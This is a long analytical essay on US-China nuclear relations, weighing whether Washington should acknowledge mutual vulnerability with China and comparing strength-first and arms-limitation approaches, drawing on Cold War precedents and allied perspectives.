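To Chinese strategists, acknowledging mutual vulnerability means more than admitting a fact. An American official could truthfully say that China can retaliate while the Pentagon kept looking for ways to stop it from doing so. Dunn and Roberts therefore distinguish acknowledging vulnerability from accepting it, which means giving up efforts to undermine China's deterrent. In Roberts's version, the United States would continue to compete but would not build conventional strike forces and homeland defences that together deprived China of assured retaliation.

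### Damage greater than the stakes

Perkovich is a little unfair when he complains in the Carnegie Endowment paper that neither supporters nor opponents of mutual vulnerability define it. Roberts and the arms control scholar Heather Williams both define it in Santoro's volume, but their definitions rest on "devastating" retaliation or "unacceptable" damage, and they don't say how to measure either. Perkovich proposes that two countries are mutually vulnerable if neither can physically prevent the other from inflicting destruction that outweighs the territory or other stakes in dispute.

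Suppose the United States and China would each lose 100 units in a nuclear war. In a dispute, the United States stands to lose 20 and China 60. Both are vulnerable under Perkovich's definition, because each would lose more in the war than in the dispute. Yet each will stand firm if the risk of nuclear war is low enough. If a country that stands firm loses nothing unless war breaks out, the United States does better to give way once the risk passes 20%, because a 20% chance of losing 100 is as bad as losing 20 for certain. China does better to give way only once the risk passes 60%.

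Perkovich admits that this inequality makes mutual vulnerability less stabilising than it first appears. The side that cares less may pretend to be reckless, as Richard Nixon did when he put US nuclear forces on alert in 1969. Or it may plan to use a few small nuclear weapons to frighten the other side into backing down. His definition is meant to discourage such plans by making clear that each country will keep the means to raise the damage to an intolerable level. But he concedes that no definition can stop a leader from believing that a limited nuclear war would stay limited.

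### Why say it aloud

Perkovich gives four reasons for acknowledging mutual vulnerability and basing policy on it. One is realism. Both countries have the means to build enough weapons to overwhelm any defence, and a government that ignores this may take reckless risks or waste money. Roberts agrees that the technology to block Chinese retaliation doesn't exist. He points out that even a perfect defence against ballistic missiles would leave China with other, slower ways to deliver nuclear weapons.

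Perkovich also thinks there is no hope of limiting an arms race or preventing crises from becoming more dangerous without acknowledging mutual vulnerability. Roberts adds that Chinese leaders who doubted their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack would have a reason to fire first in a crisis. The United States therefore has its own interest in China being confident that it can retaliate.

Third, Perkovich expects politicians in Washington and allied capitals to put more effort into diplomacy and non-nuclear defence once they admit that they can't escape vulnerability. He would spend first on communications and surveillance networks that can survive attack, on protecting aircraft at their bases and on hunting submarines. His last reason, which he also gives for dialogue in general, is that a fair offer puts the burden on Beijing and wins support from other countries if Beijing refuses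 it.

Roberts expects less from China. He thinks a clear answer might have eased Chinese fears in 2001, when the United States announced it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, its 1972 agreement with Moscow limiting missile defences. Since then, Chinese leaders have formed firm views of American intentions and invested heavily in their response. He now thinks the main benefit would be clarity for the United States and its allies, which can't decide what to compete for until they know what kind of nuclear relationship they want.

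Roberts would prefer that an understanding on mutual vulnerability emerge from sustained, high-level talks, with Congress and allies consulted along the way, because a commitment that a president simply announced could disappear with the next election. Zhao thinks acknowledging that mutual vulnerability already exists could reduce Chinese anxiety, but he doubts that the United States will formally accept it until the two governments have worked out what each expects of the other. Of the three, only Perkovich would have Washington acknowledge it first and ask for nothing in return. He argues that China has the stronger position when it refuses to make concessions in exchange for an admission of reality, and that negotiating them would take a very long time at best.

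### What Washington and Moscow actually said

People who favour acknowledgement often cite Cold War precedents, but Williams, who examined the record for Santoro's volume, found these much vaguer than their reputation suggests. She distinguishes three forms of acknowledgement. It is tacit when a country's forces and doctrine reflect it, for example when the country stops pursuing superiority. It is ambiguous when leaders speak of the dangers of nuclear war but avoid terms such as "mutual vulnerability", and explicit when they use such a term or openly renounce superiority.

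The Basic Principles that Nixon signed in Moscow in May 1972 were ambiguous. The two governments promised to do their utmost to prevent nuclear war and agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" was inconsistent with that aim. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had handed a draft to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, the month before. Kissinger kept it from the rest of the government because he did not want the agencies' comments. Nixon had a pledge not to use nuclear weapons removed because he feared how European allies would take it, but some of them still complained about the final text.

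In Geneva in 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also said neither country would seek military superiority, which on its own looks like explicit acknowledgement of mutual vulnerability. But during the same summit Reagan told Gorbachev there was something "uncivilized" about mutual assured destruction, the standard American name for the condition, and he kept promoting a missile shield to escape it. Williams classes the statement as ambiguous for that reason.

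She concludes that such statements helped the two governments keep talking but did not necessarily reassure either. After 1972 the United States respected the new limits on missile numbers but sought an advantage by putting several warheads on each missile. A 1982 American intelligence estimate found that Soviet leaders had not accepted mutual vulnerability as a desirable or permanent basis for the relationship.

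Dunn draws a more hopeful lesson from the same years. He accepts that American military planners kept looking for an advantage, but argues that treaties blocked any real escape from vulnerability and that presidents, not planners, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Because his argument depends on those treaties, it suggests that acknowledging vulnerability can matter when binding limits accompany it. No such limits exist between the United States and China.

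Neither superpower made acknowledgement a condition for talking. The statements came at the end of summits and near the start of longer negotiations. Williams suggests that Washington could follow this pattern by raising the subject within a wider dialogue or by agreeing on a deliberately ambiguous joint statement. It could also invite Xi to make the first move and explain what he wants. If Beijing refused, saying its no-first-use pledge was already a sufficient gesture, she would infer that it wanted the acknowledgement for political effect.

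### How to say it, and what to ask for

Dunn assumes that Washington has decided to acknowledge mutual vulnerability and compares five ways of doing it.

| Method | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A mid-level official mentions it in routine testimony | Perhaps slightly less opposition in Congress and among allies | Too minor to reassure Beijing |
| A cabinet secretary or a major policy document states it | Chinese officials would take it more seriously | More opposition, and no assurance of anything in return |
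| A joint statement announcing official nuclear talks includes it | Washington gets the talks it has long wanted | The talks may achieve nothing |
| The two presidents include it in a summit statement | Xi's agreement would authorise his officials to cooperate | Probably more opposition still |
| The two governments make it part of an early agreement reached in talks | Washington can ask for specific steps in exchange | It takes longest, and China may refuse |

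Dunn prefers the last method. He would ask China, among other things, to state where its buildup will end, for example by setting a ceiling on warheads or promising not to match American and Russian numbers. He also suggests a mutual pledge of no first strategic attacks. This would include the no-first-use commitment China has long sought from the United States, and would also forbid conventional, cyber and space attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. Dunn thinks a joint working group on how a crisis might escalate by accident or misjudgement would be useful even if it produced no agreement.

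Dunn doubts that an American acknowledgement of mutual vulnerability alone would persuade China to reveal more about its nuclear plans. China would want to know whether the United States also accepted its vulnerability and would still do so in wartime. He therefore proposes that the two countries trade restraints. The United States might limit missile defences if China limited hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at high speed and are hard to intercept. Or it might limit long-range conventional strike forces if China disclosed its nuclear plans and accepted some limits on them.

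These trades would deal with the cheap-talk problem better than a statement alone, because a president who planned to escape vulnerability would find it hard to give up the interceptors that make escape possible. Costlow predicts that an acknowledgement would provoke attack advertisements and anger members of Congress. But a dishonest president would face the same backlash as an honest one, so Beijing would learn little from it about American intentions.

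If the answer is no, Dunn would have officials keep repeating what Americans have long said in unofficial meetings, that vulnerability is a fact and needs no declaration. The State Department's International Security Advisory Board called it a "fact of life" in 2012. Dunn warns against announcing that the United States recognises its vulnerability but will not accept it, because that would confirm China's worst fears without making the vulnerability any more feasible to escape.

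### Whether acknowledgement would embolden Beijing

The main objection to acknowledgement is that China would treat it as permission. Kori Schake, an American defence scholar whose 2012 congressional testimony Costlow quotes, thought Beijing would conclude that the United States intended to sacrifice any interests that conflicted with China's. Masashi Murano, who wrote the Japanese chapter in Santoro's volume, bases a similar worry on the stability-instability paradox. If two countries know that a nuclear war would ruin both, each becomes less afraid that the other will start one, so a small conventional attack may look safer.

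Murano thinks Asia has become more exposed to this problem. In Cold War Europe, NATO had weaker conventional forces than the Soviet bloc and relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first. In Asia, the United States had the stronger conventional forces, so it needed nuclear weapons mainly to deter Soviet nuclear use. China's missiles, ships and aircraft are eroding that advantage. China's coast guard is more than twice the size of Japan's, and a 2021 Chinese law gives it vaguely defined authority to use force.

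Defenders of acknowledgement reply that the danger comes from China's weapons, not from an American description of them. Murano himself expects China to become more assertive "regardless of what Washington says". Perkovich argues that Chinese leaders, who already think the United States wants to dominate Asia and overthrow them, would have to be very naive to change their minds because of a friendly declaration.

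That reply is too simple, because governments do draw conclusions from each other's statements. Roberts recalls that the Obama administration tried to reassure China with messages of cooperation and restraint, but Beijing took them as signs of retreat. In the example above, a Chinese leader who hears an acknowledgement might lower his estimate of the American stake from 20 to 10. He would then expect Washington to give way at a 10% risk of nuclear war instead of 20%. Roberts accepts that acknowledgement could increase Chinese risk-taking if the United States did nothing else. He would combine it with stronger regional forces so that nobody could mistake it for withdrawal.

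The historical evidence fits the paradox but reveals little about the effect of declaring mutual vulnerability. Sugio Takahashi, a Japanese defence scholar whose argument Roberts reports, observes that Washington accepted mutual vulnerability with Moscow in the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union then built up its nuclear forces for a decade and invaded Afghanistan, and a crisis arose over missiles in Europe. Takahashi credits the peaceful ending largely to luck, since nobody could have counted on Gorbachev. But the Soviet Union could already devastate the United States before it signed the treaty, so this history does not show whether acknowledging vulnerability had any effect beyond that of the weapons themselves. Soviet leaders also had reasons to invade Afghanistan that were unrelated to the treaty.

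In the more recent case of Ukraine, Murano argues that Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats deterred the United States and NATO from sending forces, and that President Biden's repeated warnings about a third world war alarmed people in Japan. The case supports the idea that a nuclear-armed attacker can keep stronger opponents out of a conventional war, but it doesn't show that an American acknowledgement of mutual vulnerability encouraged the attack.

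China expanded its coast guard and put pressure on islands that Japan controls while Washington was declining to acknowledge mutual vulnerability. Withholding the acknowledgment evidently did not prevent these actions, though they might have been worse if Washington had made it.

Zhao reports the most worrying evidence for the opponents' case. He writes that some Chinese experts think the nuclear buildup makes China more able to take control of territory it claims, including Taiwan by force if necessary. They hope that a vulnerable United States will stay out of the war. He also reports that Chinese experts expect acknowledgement to imply respect for China's "core interests", a phrase that could cover Taiwan, other territorial claims and the Communist Party's hold on power. If Washington acknowledged mutual vulnerability and kept arming Taiwan, Beijing could accuse it of breaking its word.

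Costlow expects such accusations and calls the declaration a "Trojan horse". Both countries would seem to accept the same rule, but China, with the smaller arsenal, could use it to denounce each new American weapon. He also doubts that the lack of an American acknowledgement caused China's buildup. The United States has never acknowledged vulnerability to China, yet the Chinese arsenal grew slowly for most of the period since China's first nuclear test in 1964. The United States also cut its stockpile by more than 80% after the Cold War and kept no more than 44 interceptors for homeland defence.

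The timing weakens any claim that acknowledging mutual vulnerability would by itself stop the buildup. It doesn't prove that American policy was irrelevant, because better sensors and precise conventional weapons could make the long-standing US silence on mutual vulnerability more alarming. But Zhao, who favours reassurance, thinks political causes now matter more than US nuclear policy. Chinese experts increasingly see American criticism over Hong Kong, Xinjiang and human rights as an attempt to destabilise China. Many have concluded that only greater power will make the United States treat China with respect, a belief that acknowledging mutual vulnerability would not address.

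### What the allies would lose or gain

Japan has the most specific objections. Murano fears that acknowledgement would lead Washington to limit missile defences, which also protect against North Korea. American cities would then be more exposed to North Korean missiles, and Japanese and South Korean leaders would have more reason to doubt that a US president would risk those cities to defend them. Zhao writes that many Chinese experts regard North Korea as an excuse for defences aimed at China, but that Beijing has not explained how it thinks the United States should protect itself from North Korea.

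Murano wants the United States to consult its regional allies before it discusses mutual vulnerability with China. He also wants Japan to take part in planning how American forces would fight and control escalation. Roberts considers Japanese fears well founded but partly nostalgic, because nobody can now take away China's ability to retaliate. He wants the United States to hold talks with Japan alongside any talks with China, at an equally high level.

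South Korea has had little public debate about whether the United States should acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China. Seong-ho Sheen, who wrote the South Korean chapter, says that his country worries mainly about North Korea and wants to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing. It was caught between them in 2016, when it agreed to host an American missile defence battery and China retaliated against South Korean businesses. The retailer Lotte, which had provided the site, had to close 87 of its 112 large stores in China. Sheen expects South Korea to welcome acknowledgement if it slows the Chinese buildup and to oppose it if China becomes more aggressive. A refusal would show resolve, but it might also encourage China to build more weapons close to South Korea.

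Confidence in extended deterrence was already fragile in South Korea. In a 2021 poll by the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, cited by Sheen, nearly 87% of South Koreans believed the United States would intervene in a military conflict on the peninsula, but only 51% believed it would use nuclear weapons if North Korea attacked their country with them. Nearly 70% wanted South Korea to have its own nuclear weapons. The questions concerned North Korea, not an American statement about China, so the results can't predict how people would react to one.

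Rod Lyon, writing on Australia, had to reason from general principles because hardly anyone there had discussed acknowledging mutual vulnerability. He expects Australian leaders to notice that the risks would fall unevenly, since the American arsenal protects many countries and China's protects only China. They might still support an acknowledgement that came with stronger American protection and some Chinese acceptance of arms control, such as detailed verification of one part of its nuclear force. Lyon cites another Australian, Hugh White, who contends, contrary to the usual argument, that refusing to admit any shared vulnerability could be fatal to American credibility with its Asian allies. An ally that knows Chinese missiles can reach American cities may trust an American promise more if Washington explains how it would keep that promise despite the missiles.

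### A few warheads or hundreds

Even governments that agreed to acknowledge mutual vulnerability could disagree about how much of it they were acknowledging. Costlow distinguishes complete vulnerability, with no defences at all, from what he calls ultimate vulnerability, in which defences stop some warheads but a large attack still gets through. The Soviet Union accepted ultimate vulnerability under the ABM Treaty, keeping 100 interceptors that might have stopped a few American missiles but not an all-out attack. Costlow asks whether China would be satisfied with the ability to destroy ten American cities or would insist on a hundred, and whether it must still have that ability after an American first strike. Each government has a reason to answer dishonestly, Washington by saying that one city is enough and Beijing by saying that it needs far more.

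This disagreement became explicit at unofficial talks in 2024. Liu Chong, an arms control specialist at a leading Chinese think tank, took part and described them in an article that Sinification translated. Americans at earlier meetings had said that the United States could accept vulnerability to China but would not declare it. This time, Liu reports, a well-known American scholar said that the United States could live with Chinese retaliation by a few warheads, but that dozens or hundreds would be an "existential threat".

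In the earlier retaliation example, an average of 19 warheads got through when China had 300, and 49 when it had 600. By the American scholar's standard, even the smaller force might be too much.

Liu replies that a larger Chinese force makes an American first strike less attractive without making a Chinese one more likely. He asks why Americans should object if they do not intend to strike first, and suspects that they want to keep the ability to threaten China in a crisis. He also thinks the two sides mean different things by "stability". The Americans seem to want to preserve the existing balance of forces, while the Chinese want to remove incentives to attack, even if that takes more weapons.

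The numbers used to illustrate Perkovich's definition can show what each side might gain. Only the damage China can inflict on the United States changes; the American stake is still 20, and China holds out until the risk of nuclear war reaches 60%.

| Damage to the United States | Risk at which Washington gives way | Who gives way first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | United States |
| 40 | 50% | United States |
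| 25 | 80% | China |
| 15 | Never | China |

An American could therefore want to keep Chinese retaliation small without planning a surprise attack. If China can do less damage, the United States can run greater risks for Taiwan or Japan, and its promises to allies become more believable. But Liu's suspicion also has some basis, because a United States that can outlast China in a crisis can coerce it. In the last row, the stakes outweigh the damage, so the United States is no longer vulnerable under Perkovich's definition. A "few warheads" might deter an American president in a quarrel over a reef but not in a war over an ally's survival.

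Liu is more convincing about first strikes than about smaller conflicts. Hundreds of Chinese warheads would not be enough to disarm the much larger American arsenal, but they could make Chinese leaders more confident that Washington would stay out of a conventional war, which is the danger Murano describes. Zhao adds that mutual vulnerability has gradually deepened as China's forces have grown, and that China may now want to deter even limited nuclear use, which would take more than a few surviving warheads.

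Liu, a participant, was reporting the view of one unnamed scholar who did not speak for the US government. No official US document has publicly set such a threshold. In its 2010 missile defence review, the United States promised to maintain strategic stability with China, and in the 2019 review it said it relied on nuclear deterrence to deal with China's large and sophisticated missile forces. Neither review acknowledged mutual vulnerability, though both implied that Washington was not trying to block Chinese retaliation.

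Golden Dome is hard to reconcile with that position if, as Guo Xiaobing believes, Washington has openly aimed it at countries as powerful as China. A president who acknowledged mutual vulnerability while building the system would have to tell Beijing how many Chinese warheads the United States intends to intercept.

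## The case for strength first and the case for limits first

Some people doubt that any American statement on that question could satisfy Beijing. They think relations depend on weapons, but disagree about what to do with them. One camp wants the United States to build up its strength before it bargains, because it expects China to take American proposals seriously only when ignoring them would leave China worse off. The other wants limits on forces, because even cordial talks leave in place the missiles, sensors and interceptors that worry officials.

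### Complaints about talking to Beijing

Advocates of strength first complain that Beijing engages seriously only under pressure and treats meetings as rewards to grant or withdraw. They also say it learns more than it reveals in talks and can use them to gain time while its arsenal grows. In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, Donald Trump's arms control envoy, tried to bring China into three-way negotiations with Russia. He said the United States knew how to win arms races and could spend an adversary "into oblivion", though it would rather not.

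The complaint about rewards has a clear basis, since China refused to continue nuclear talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides had last met in November 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Rust's *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* (2026) reports that Washington wants crisis measures "siloed" from the rest of the relationship. Beijing complains that Americans call for guardrails and then provoke a confrontation. Washington has also cut off talks, suspending those with China in 2019 and breaking off a strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine.

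China is also secretive about its nuclear forces and thinking. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American research institute, finds it hard to be confident in any assessment of Chinese nuclear thinking because officials give so little meaningful detail. Tong Zhao recalls in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that Chinese state media dismissed the country's new missile silos as windmills when foreign researchers revealed them in 2021. Officials later said that China was modernising its arsenal for "reliability and safety reasons".

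But Zhao also reports that many Chinese nuclear experts didn't foresee the buildup and still don't understand its military rationale. Americans at unofficial meetings may learn little because their Chinese counterparts don't know much themselves. This makes it less likely that Beijing is outwitting its visitors, but it also weakens the case for dialogue, since defenders of Track 2 count on these experts to explain what China is doing.

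The claim that China uses talks to gain time has the least support so far. Talks give China time only if the United States delays something because of them. China began building its missile silo fields years before the November 2023 meeting, and American nuclear modernisation continued after it. The risk would be greater in a long negotiation during which the United States froze its own programmes.

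*Implications of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Modernization for the United States* (Lee and Lee, 2025), from the conservative Hudson Institute, gives another reason for distrust. It argues that China's leaders want the buildup to weaken their rivals' will to fight and erode public support for war, so that China can win without fighting. If this is right, a dialogue in which Chinese participants describe a growing arsenal could spread the fear that Beijing wants. A more cautious analysis from CEPA, a Washington think tank, finds no substantial evidence that China is likely to make nuclear weapons its main means of coercion in a conventional conflict, as Russia has. A larger arsenal could still intimidate people without an explicit threat.

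### Colby and limited nuclear options

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, makes the fullest official case for strength. In a speech quoted in VOA's *Peace Through Strength in the Indo-Pacific*, he told an audience in South Korea that stability in Asia "will be preserved by power intelligently and rightly applied". Defense Daily, a trade newsletter, reported in August 2026 that he also considers arms control talks with China "realistic", though he thinks arms control must evolve beyond treaties. The Pentagon's relations with the Chinese military have improved under him. In *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*, Smith, a Pentagon official, told guests that military ties were stronger than they had been in years. Unlike Perkovich, Colby expects diplomacy to work only when a favourable balance of power supports it.

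In a speech to the National War College, *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (Colby 2026), Colby starts with the problem in the earlier example of unequal stakes: how the United States can defend interests that are important but not existential against a nuclear-armed power that may care more. His first answer is denial, which means preventing the attacker from seizing and holding an ally's or partner's key territory. The attacker would then have to choose between tolerable failure and dangerous escalation, a choice the American president would face if denial failed. Colby also wants a "binding strategy", under which any escalation by the attacker would push more countries into the coalition against it.

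He rejects two approaches that are more ambitious. Escalation dominance, the ability to prevail at every level of violence, is "not realistically attainable" at a credible cost. Punishing the attacker until it gives up would turn the war into a contest of endurance, which usually favors the side with more at stake.

The plan includes nuclear weapons because a losing attacker might use a few of its own. In August 2026, Colby told a conference in Omaha that he feared this more than a mass attack on the United States (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026). He wants "rationally employable, limited options that advantage us" (quoted in Liang, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026). Liang thinks this probably means more types of tactical nuclear weapon, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields. The navy already plans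 to field a nuclear-capable cruise missile by 2032, and a Senate committee has recommended new air-launched and ground-launched weapons.

With the stakes used earlier, the United States stands to lose 20 units in a dispute and 100 in an all-out nuclear war, so no sensible president would start such a war over the dispute. Suppose a limited strike would win the dispute with a loss of only 5, but might grow into the larger war. The strike is worth ordering if that risk is below 15%, because at 15% the expected loss is 5 plus 15% of 100, or 20, the same as the loss from the dispute. An American threat to launch such a strike is therefore more believable than a threat of mutual ruin.

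By the same calculation, China, with 60 at stake and the same costs, would find a limited strike worthwhile up to a risk of 55%. Colby's objection to contests of endurance therefore applies to his own nuclear options, and he needs conventional denial to work so that a president never has to rely on those options. Nobody could check in a war whether the risk was below the 15% threshold, because two nuclear-armed countries have never exchanged even limited nuclear strikes and there is no record from which to estimate it.

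Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, says more launchers and platforms in the region would "raise the threshold" at which an adversary considered using nuclear weapons there. Keay and Peters (2026), two analysts at the Heritage Foundation, want a stronger regional nuclear force for a similar reason. In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, they cite an exercise called Azure Dragon, which found that a conventional war over Taiwan could lead to limited nuclear war. The exercise shows how such a war might start, but a simulation can't establish whether more American weapons would prevent it.

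Neither Colby nor Correll made clear whether the United States would use the new weapons first or only in response. Liang points to a 2022 report in which Colby and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defence industries. If Chinese planners have read it, Correll's assurance that the aim is "deterrence, first and foremost" will probably not satisfy them.

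At the same conference, Colby came close to acknowledging mutual vulnerability. Because both countries have nuclear weapons, he said, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". NBC News reported that the review would also play down the traditional requirement to limit damage by destroying enemy weapons. An unnamed congressional staffer told NBC it was hard to imagine a study more at odds with Trump's promise to make the nuclear deterrent "great again". Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at Carnegie, told Breaking Defense that Washington had only postponed the problem of limiting damage from Russia and China at once. He did not expect Washington to give up its ability to limit damage from either.

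### What NATO's missiles achieved

Advocates of strength often appeal to the Cold War. Strategic Simplicity's *The Incompleteness Theorem*, a newsletter essay, argues that conventional modernisation, limited nuclear options, stronger regional nuclear forces and cohesive alliances met the Soviet challenge, so a similar combination should work now. The essay concedes that some people dispute this reading of history. The case most relevant to bargaining began in 1979.

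In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing older missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, of which 108 would be Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 would be cruise missiles. It offered Moscow negotiations at the same time, so diplomats called this the dual-track decision.

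Moscow at first refused to negotiate unless NATO dropped its plan, but gave up that condition in mid-1980. Formal talks opened in Geneva in November 1981. Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own in the same class, and many Western observers assumed he had chosen terms Moscow could not accept. In 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise during a walk in the Jura mountains, but neither government accepted it. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out.

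The United States and the Soviet Union resumed arms control talks in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

This history supports the leverage argument. Moscow dropped its precondition while NATO held to its plan. After the American missiles were in place, Moscow gave up more than two missiles for each one the United States gave up. If NATO had planned no deployment, it would have had nothing comparable to trade.

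But the deployment first led to a break of almost sixteen months in negotiations. The treaty also resembled Reagan's 1981 proposal, which Soviet leaders had rejected both before the missiles arrived and while they were arriving. By 1987 the Soviet Union had faced those missiles for several years, but it also had a new leader, Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on the arms race, and one case isn't enough to separate the two causes. Early that year Gorbachev stopped making limits on Reagan's missile shield a condition of the treaty, a concession that is hard to attribute to missiles in West Germany.

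NATO also told Moscow in advance what would lead it to cancel the deployment. The published accounts of Colby's and Correll's August remarks mention no Chinese step that would lead Washington to cancel its new tactical weapons. Unless a country says what would end the pressure, the other side has a reason to build more weapons but no particular reason to negotiate.

Supporters of limits can also cite this episode, because it ended in a treaty with inspections. Jiang (2026), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lists the INF Treaty among the agreements that prevented "an endless arms race". China never joined the treaty and was free to build missiles in the ranges it banned. The United States withdrew in 2019 and showed interest in placing conventional missiles near China. According to Zhao, that added to Beijing's fear of a non-nuclear attack on its deterrent.

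### Whether pressure drove China's buildup

Pressure may help against a government that is building weapons to gain an advantage but backfire against one that is building them out of fear. The difference matters a great deal in the earlier assurance game, where Washington gets 4 if both countries hold back, 2 if both build and 0 if China builds alone.

Suppose that a fearful China would stop building if the United States held back but would continue if the United States built. A China that seeks advantage would continue if the United States held back, but American pressure might bring it to an agreement worth 4 to Washington. If pressure succeeds half the time, Washington does better by building when the chance that China seeks advantage is above 40%. In the last column of the table, falling behind is assumed to be less harmful, so Washington gets 1 instead of 0 when China builds alone. That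 may be more realistic while the American stockpile is six times as large as China's.

| How often pressure wins an agreement from a China that seeks advantage | Chance of such a China above which building is better | The same, if falling behind costs less |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 67% |
| Half the time | 40% | 50% |
| Always | 33% | 40% |

An American who is fairly sure that China seeks advantage should therefore favour building, even if pressure never wins an agreement. Someone fairly sure that China is afraid should favour holding back, even if pressure would always work on a more ambitious China. NATO's method of pairing missiles with an offer could do better than either choice if a fearful government also accepted the offer.

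Zhao's 2024 study complicates this, because he thinks both insecurity and ambition drive Xi Jinping. He doubts that American military technology was the main cause of the buildup, because American improvements were gradual and China did not expand its forces much after Reagan announced his missile shield in 1983 or after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Silos are also not the cheapest answer to missile defence. Russia had the same worry and developed unusual delivery systems that could get around the defences. Zhao also questions why China would deny the buildup if American weapons were the main reason, since it could have blamed Washington.

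Zhao thinks the decision to expand the arsenal was political. Xi expected tension with Washington to rise and ordered an initial expansion, then accelerated it as relations got worse. Chinese leaders since Mao have valued nuclear weapons for the standing they bring, and in 2016 Xi called them a "strategic pillar" of great-power status. In Zhao's account, Xi also hopes that a larger arsenal will change how Americans see the balance of power, and so compel a "strong enemy" to accept peaceful coexistence with China and its political system.

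Zhang answers Zhao's point about 1983 by arguing that American missile defences did not alarm Beijing then, because China was building its force against the Soviet Union and the United States was almost an ally. China came to regard the United States as its main adversary only after 2011, and Zhang says the military reforms of 2015–16 set the scale of the new force. He still thinks the main reason for the buildup is China's fear that American weapons and defences could prevent it from retaliating. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because Zhang's also depends on a political judgement about which country is the main adversary.

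Zhang's dates also count against the view that American pressure alone caused the buildup. China had settled the scale of the force before Trump's first presidency, the end of the INF Treaty and Golden Dome, so none of those can explain the original decision. They could still explain why China sped up the buildup, as Zhao argues. The evidence is weaker for the claim that pressure restrains Beijing, since the Chinese arsenal more than doubled between 2019 and 2026 while American policy was hardening. Defenders of that claim can reply that pressure may take years to work, as NATO waited eight years for the INF Treaty.

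Chinese leaders seem to have reached their own version of the strength-first argument. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises a later essay in which Zhao traces the buildup largely to a belief that looking weak was inviting American assertiveness. If leaders in both capitals believe that weakness invites aggression, each will take the other's preparations as proof that they are right.

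The two sides also can't count on each other to understand what their military moves mean. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine 2026) recounts a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team believed it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If moves meant to show restraint could alarm the other team, deploying new nuclear weapons in the region would be an even riskier way to invite negotiations.

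### Why others want limits on forces

Supporters of limits accept Zhang's point that Chinese planners fear particular American capabilities, and they conclude that the two governments must address those capabilities. A Chinese official may understand why the United States is building interceptors and still have to plan for them. Rust makes a similar point about the warmer tone of 2026, saying Beijing will wait to see whether American actions undermine the friendlier words. China's paper on arms control criticises missile defence systems and nuclear sharing with allies, which Asia Times reads as aimed at the United States.

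American advocates of restraint add that expanding the arsenal could be self-defeating. Tyler Bowen asks in *Restrain and Hedge* (2026) whether a bigger arsenal might make the United States less safe. Liang reports that opponents of a larger strategic force expect Russia and China to expand their own forces in response. Supporters answer that the United States may have to deter both countries at the same time.

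With three large arsenals, those demands soon become impossible to satisfy together. If Washington insisted on as many weapons as Russia and China combined, and Moscow insisted on as many as Washington, China could have none. There is more room for compromise than this example suggests, because military planners consider targets and the weapons that would survive an attack, not just totals. But the example shows why a ceiling that two countries could accept may fail with three.

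China has long refused to join arms control negotiations until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. It argues that limits at present levels would lock in an American stockpile six times the size of its own, and that inspections would reveal targets to a stronger opponent. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control chief, said China would gladly join talks if the United States came down to its level. That level was then a few hundred warheads, so Americans generally treated the offer as a refusal.

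Trump gave a more specific account of the Chinese position in November 2026, before he met Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. He told Fox News that he would love China to stop building, and that the Chinese reply was "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" In Arms Control Today's version, the word "stop" in China's side of the bargain is in brackets, so the promised halt is partly an editor's reading of Trump's words. Trump is also the only source for the exchange, and he did not say who made the offer or when.

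The proposal's effect depends on which weapons count. If all 2,000 came from the American military stockpile, 1,700 would remain, or 2.7 for every Chinese warhead. If the United States could count the 1,342 retired warheads already awaiting dismantlement, it would have to remove only 658 from the stockpile, leaving 3,042. Trump seems to have had the harsher version in mind. He told Reuters, in an interview that The Jerusalem Post carried, that it was very hard for anyone to say "We have 4,000 nuclear weapons, we'll give up half".

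The United States would give up existing weapons in return for China not building more. Stopping at 620 warheads would keep China about 380 short of the 1,000 that the Pentagon expects it to have by 2030, so the United States would remove roughly five warheads for each one China did not build by then. The bargain would look better if China intended to keep building after 2030. But unless Russia also made cuts, the United States would have less than half of the 3,800 weapons that Trump attributed to Russia.

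The cut would also do little to ease the fears Zhang attributes to Chinese planners. Aiming two warheads at each of China's 320 new silos would take 640 warheads, and even an American stockpile of 1,700 would be more than enough. Limits on interceptors or on the sensors that track mobile missiles would address those fears more directly, although limits on sensors would be very hard to verify.

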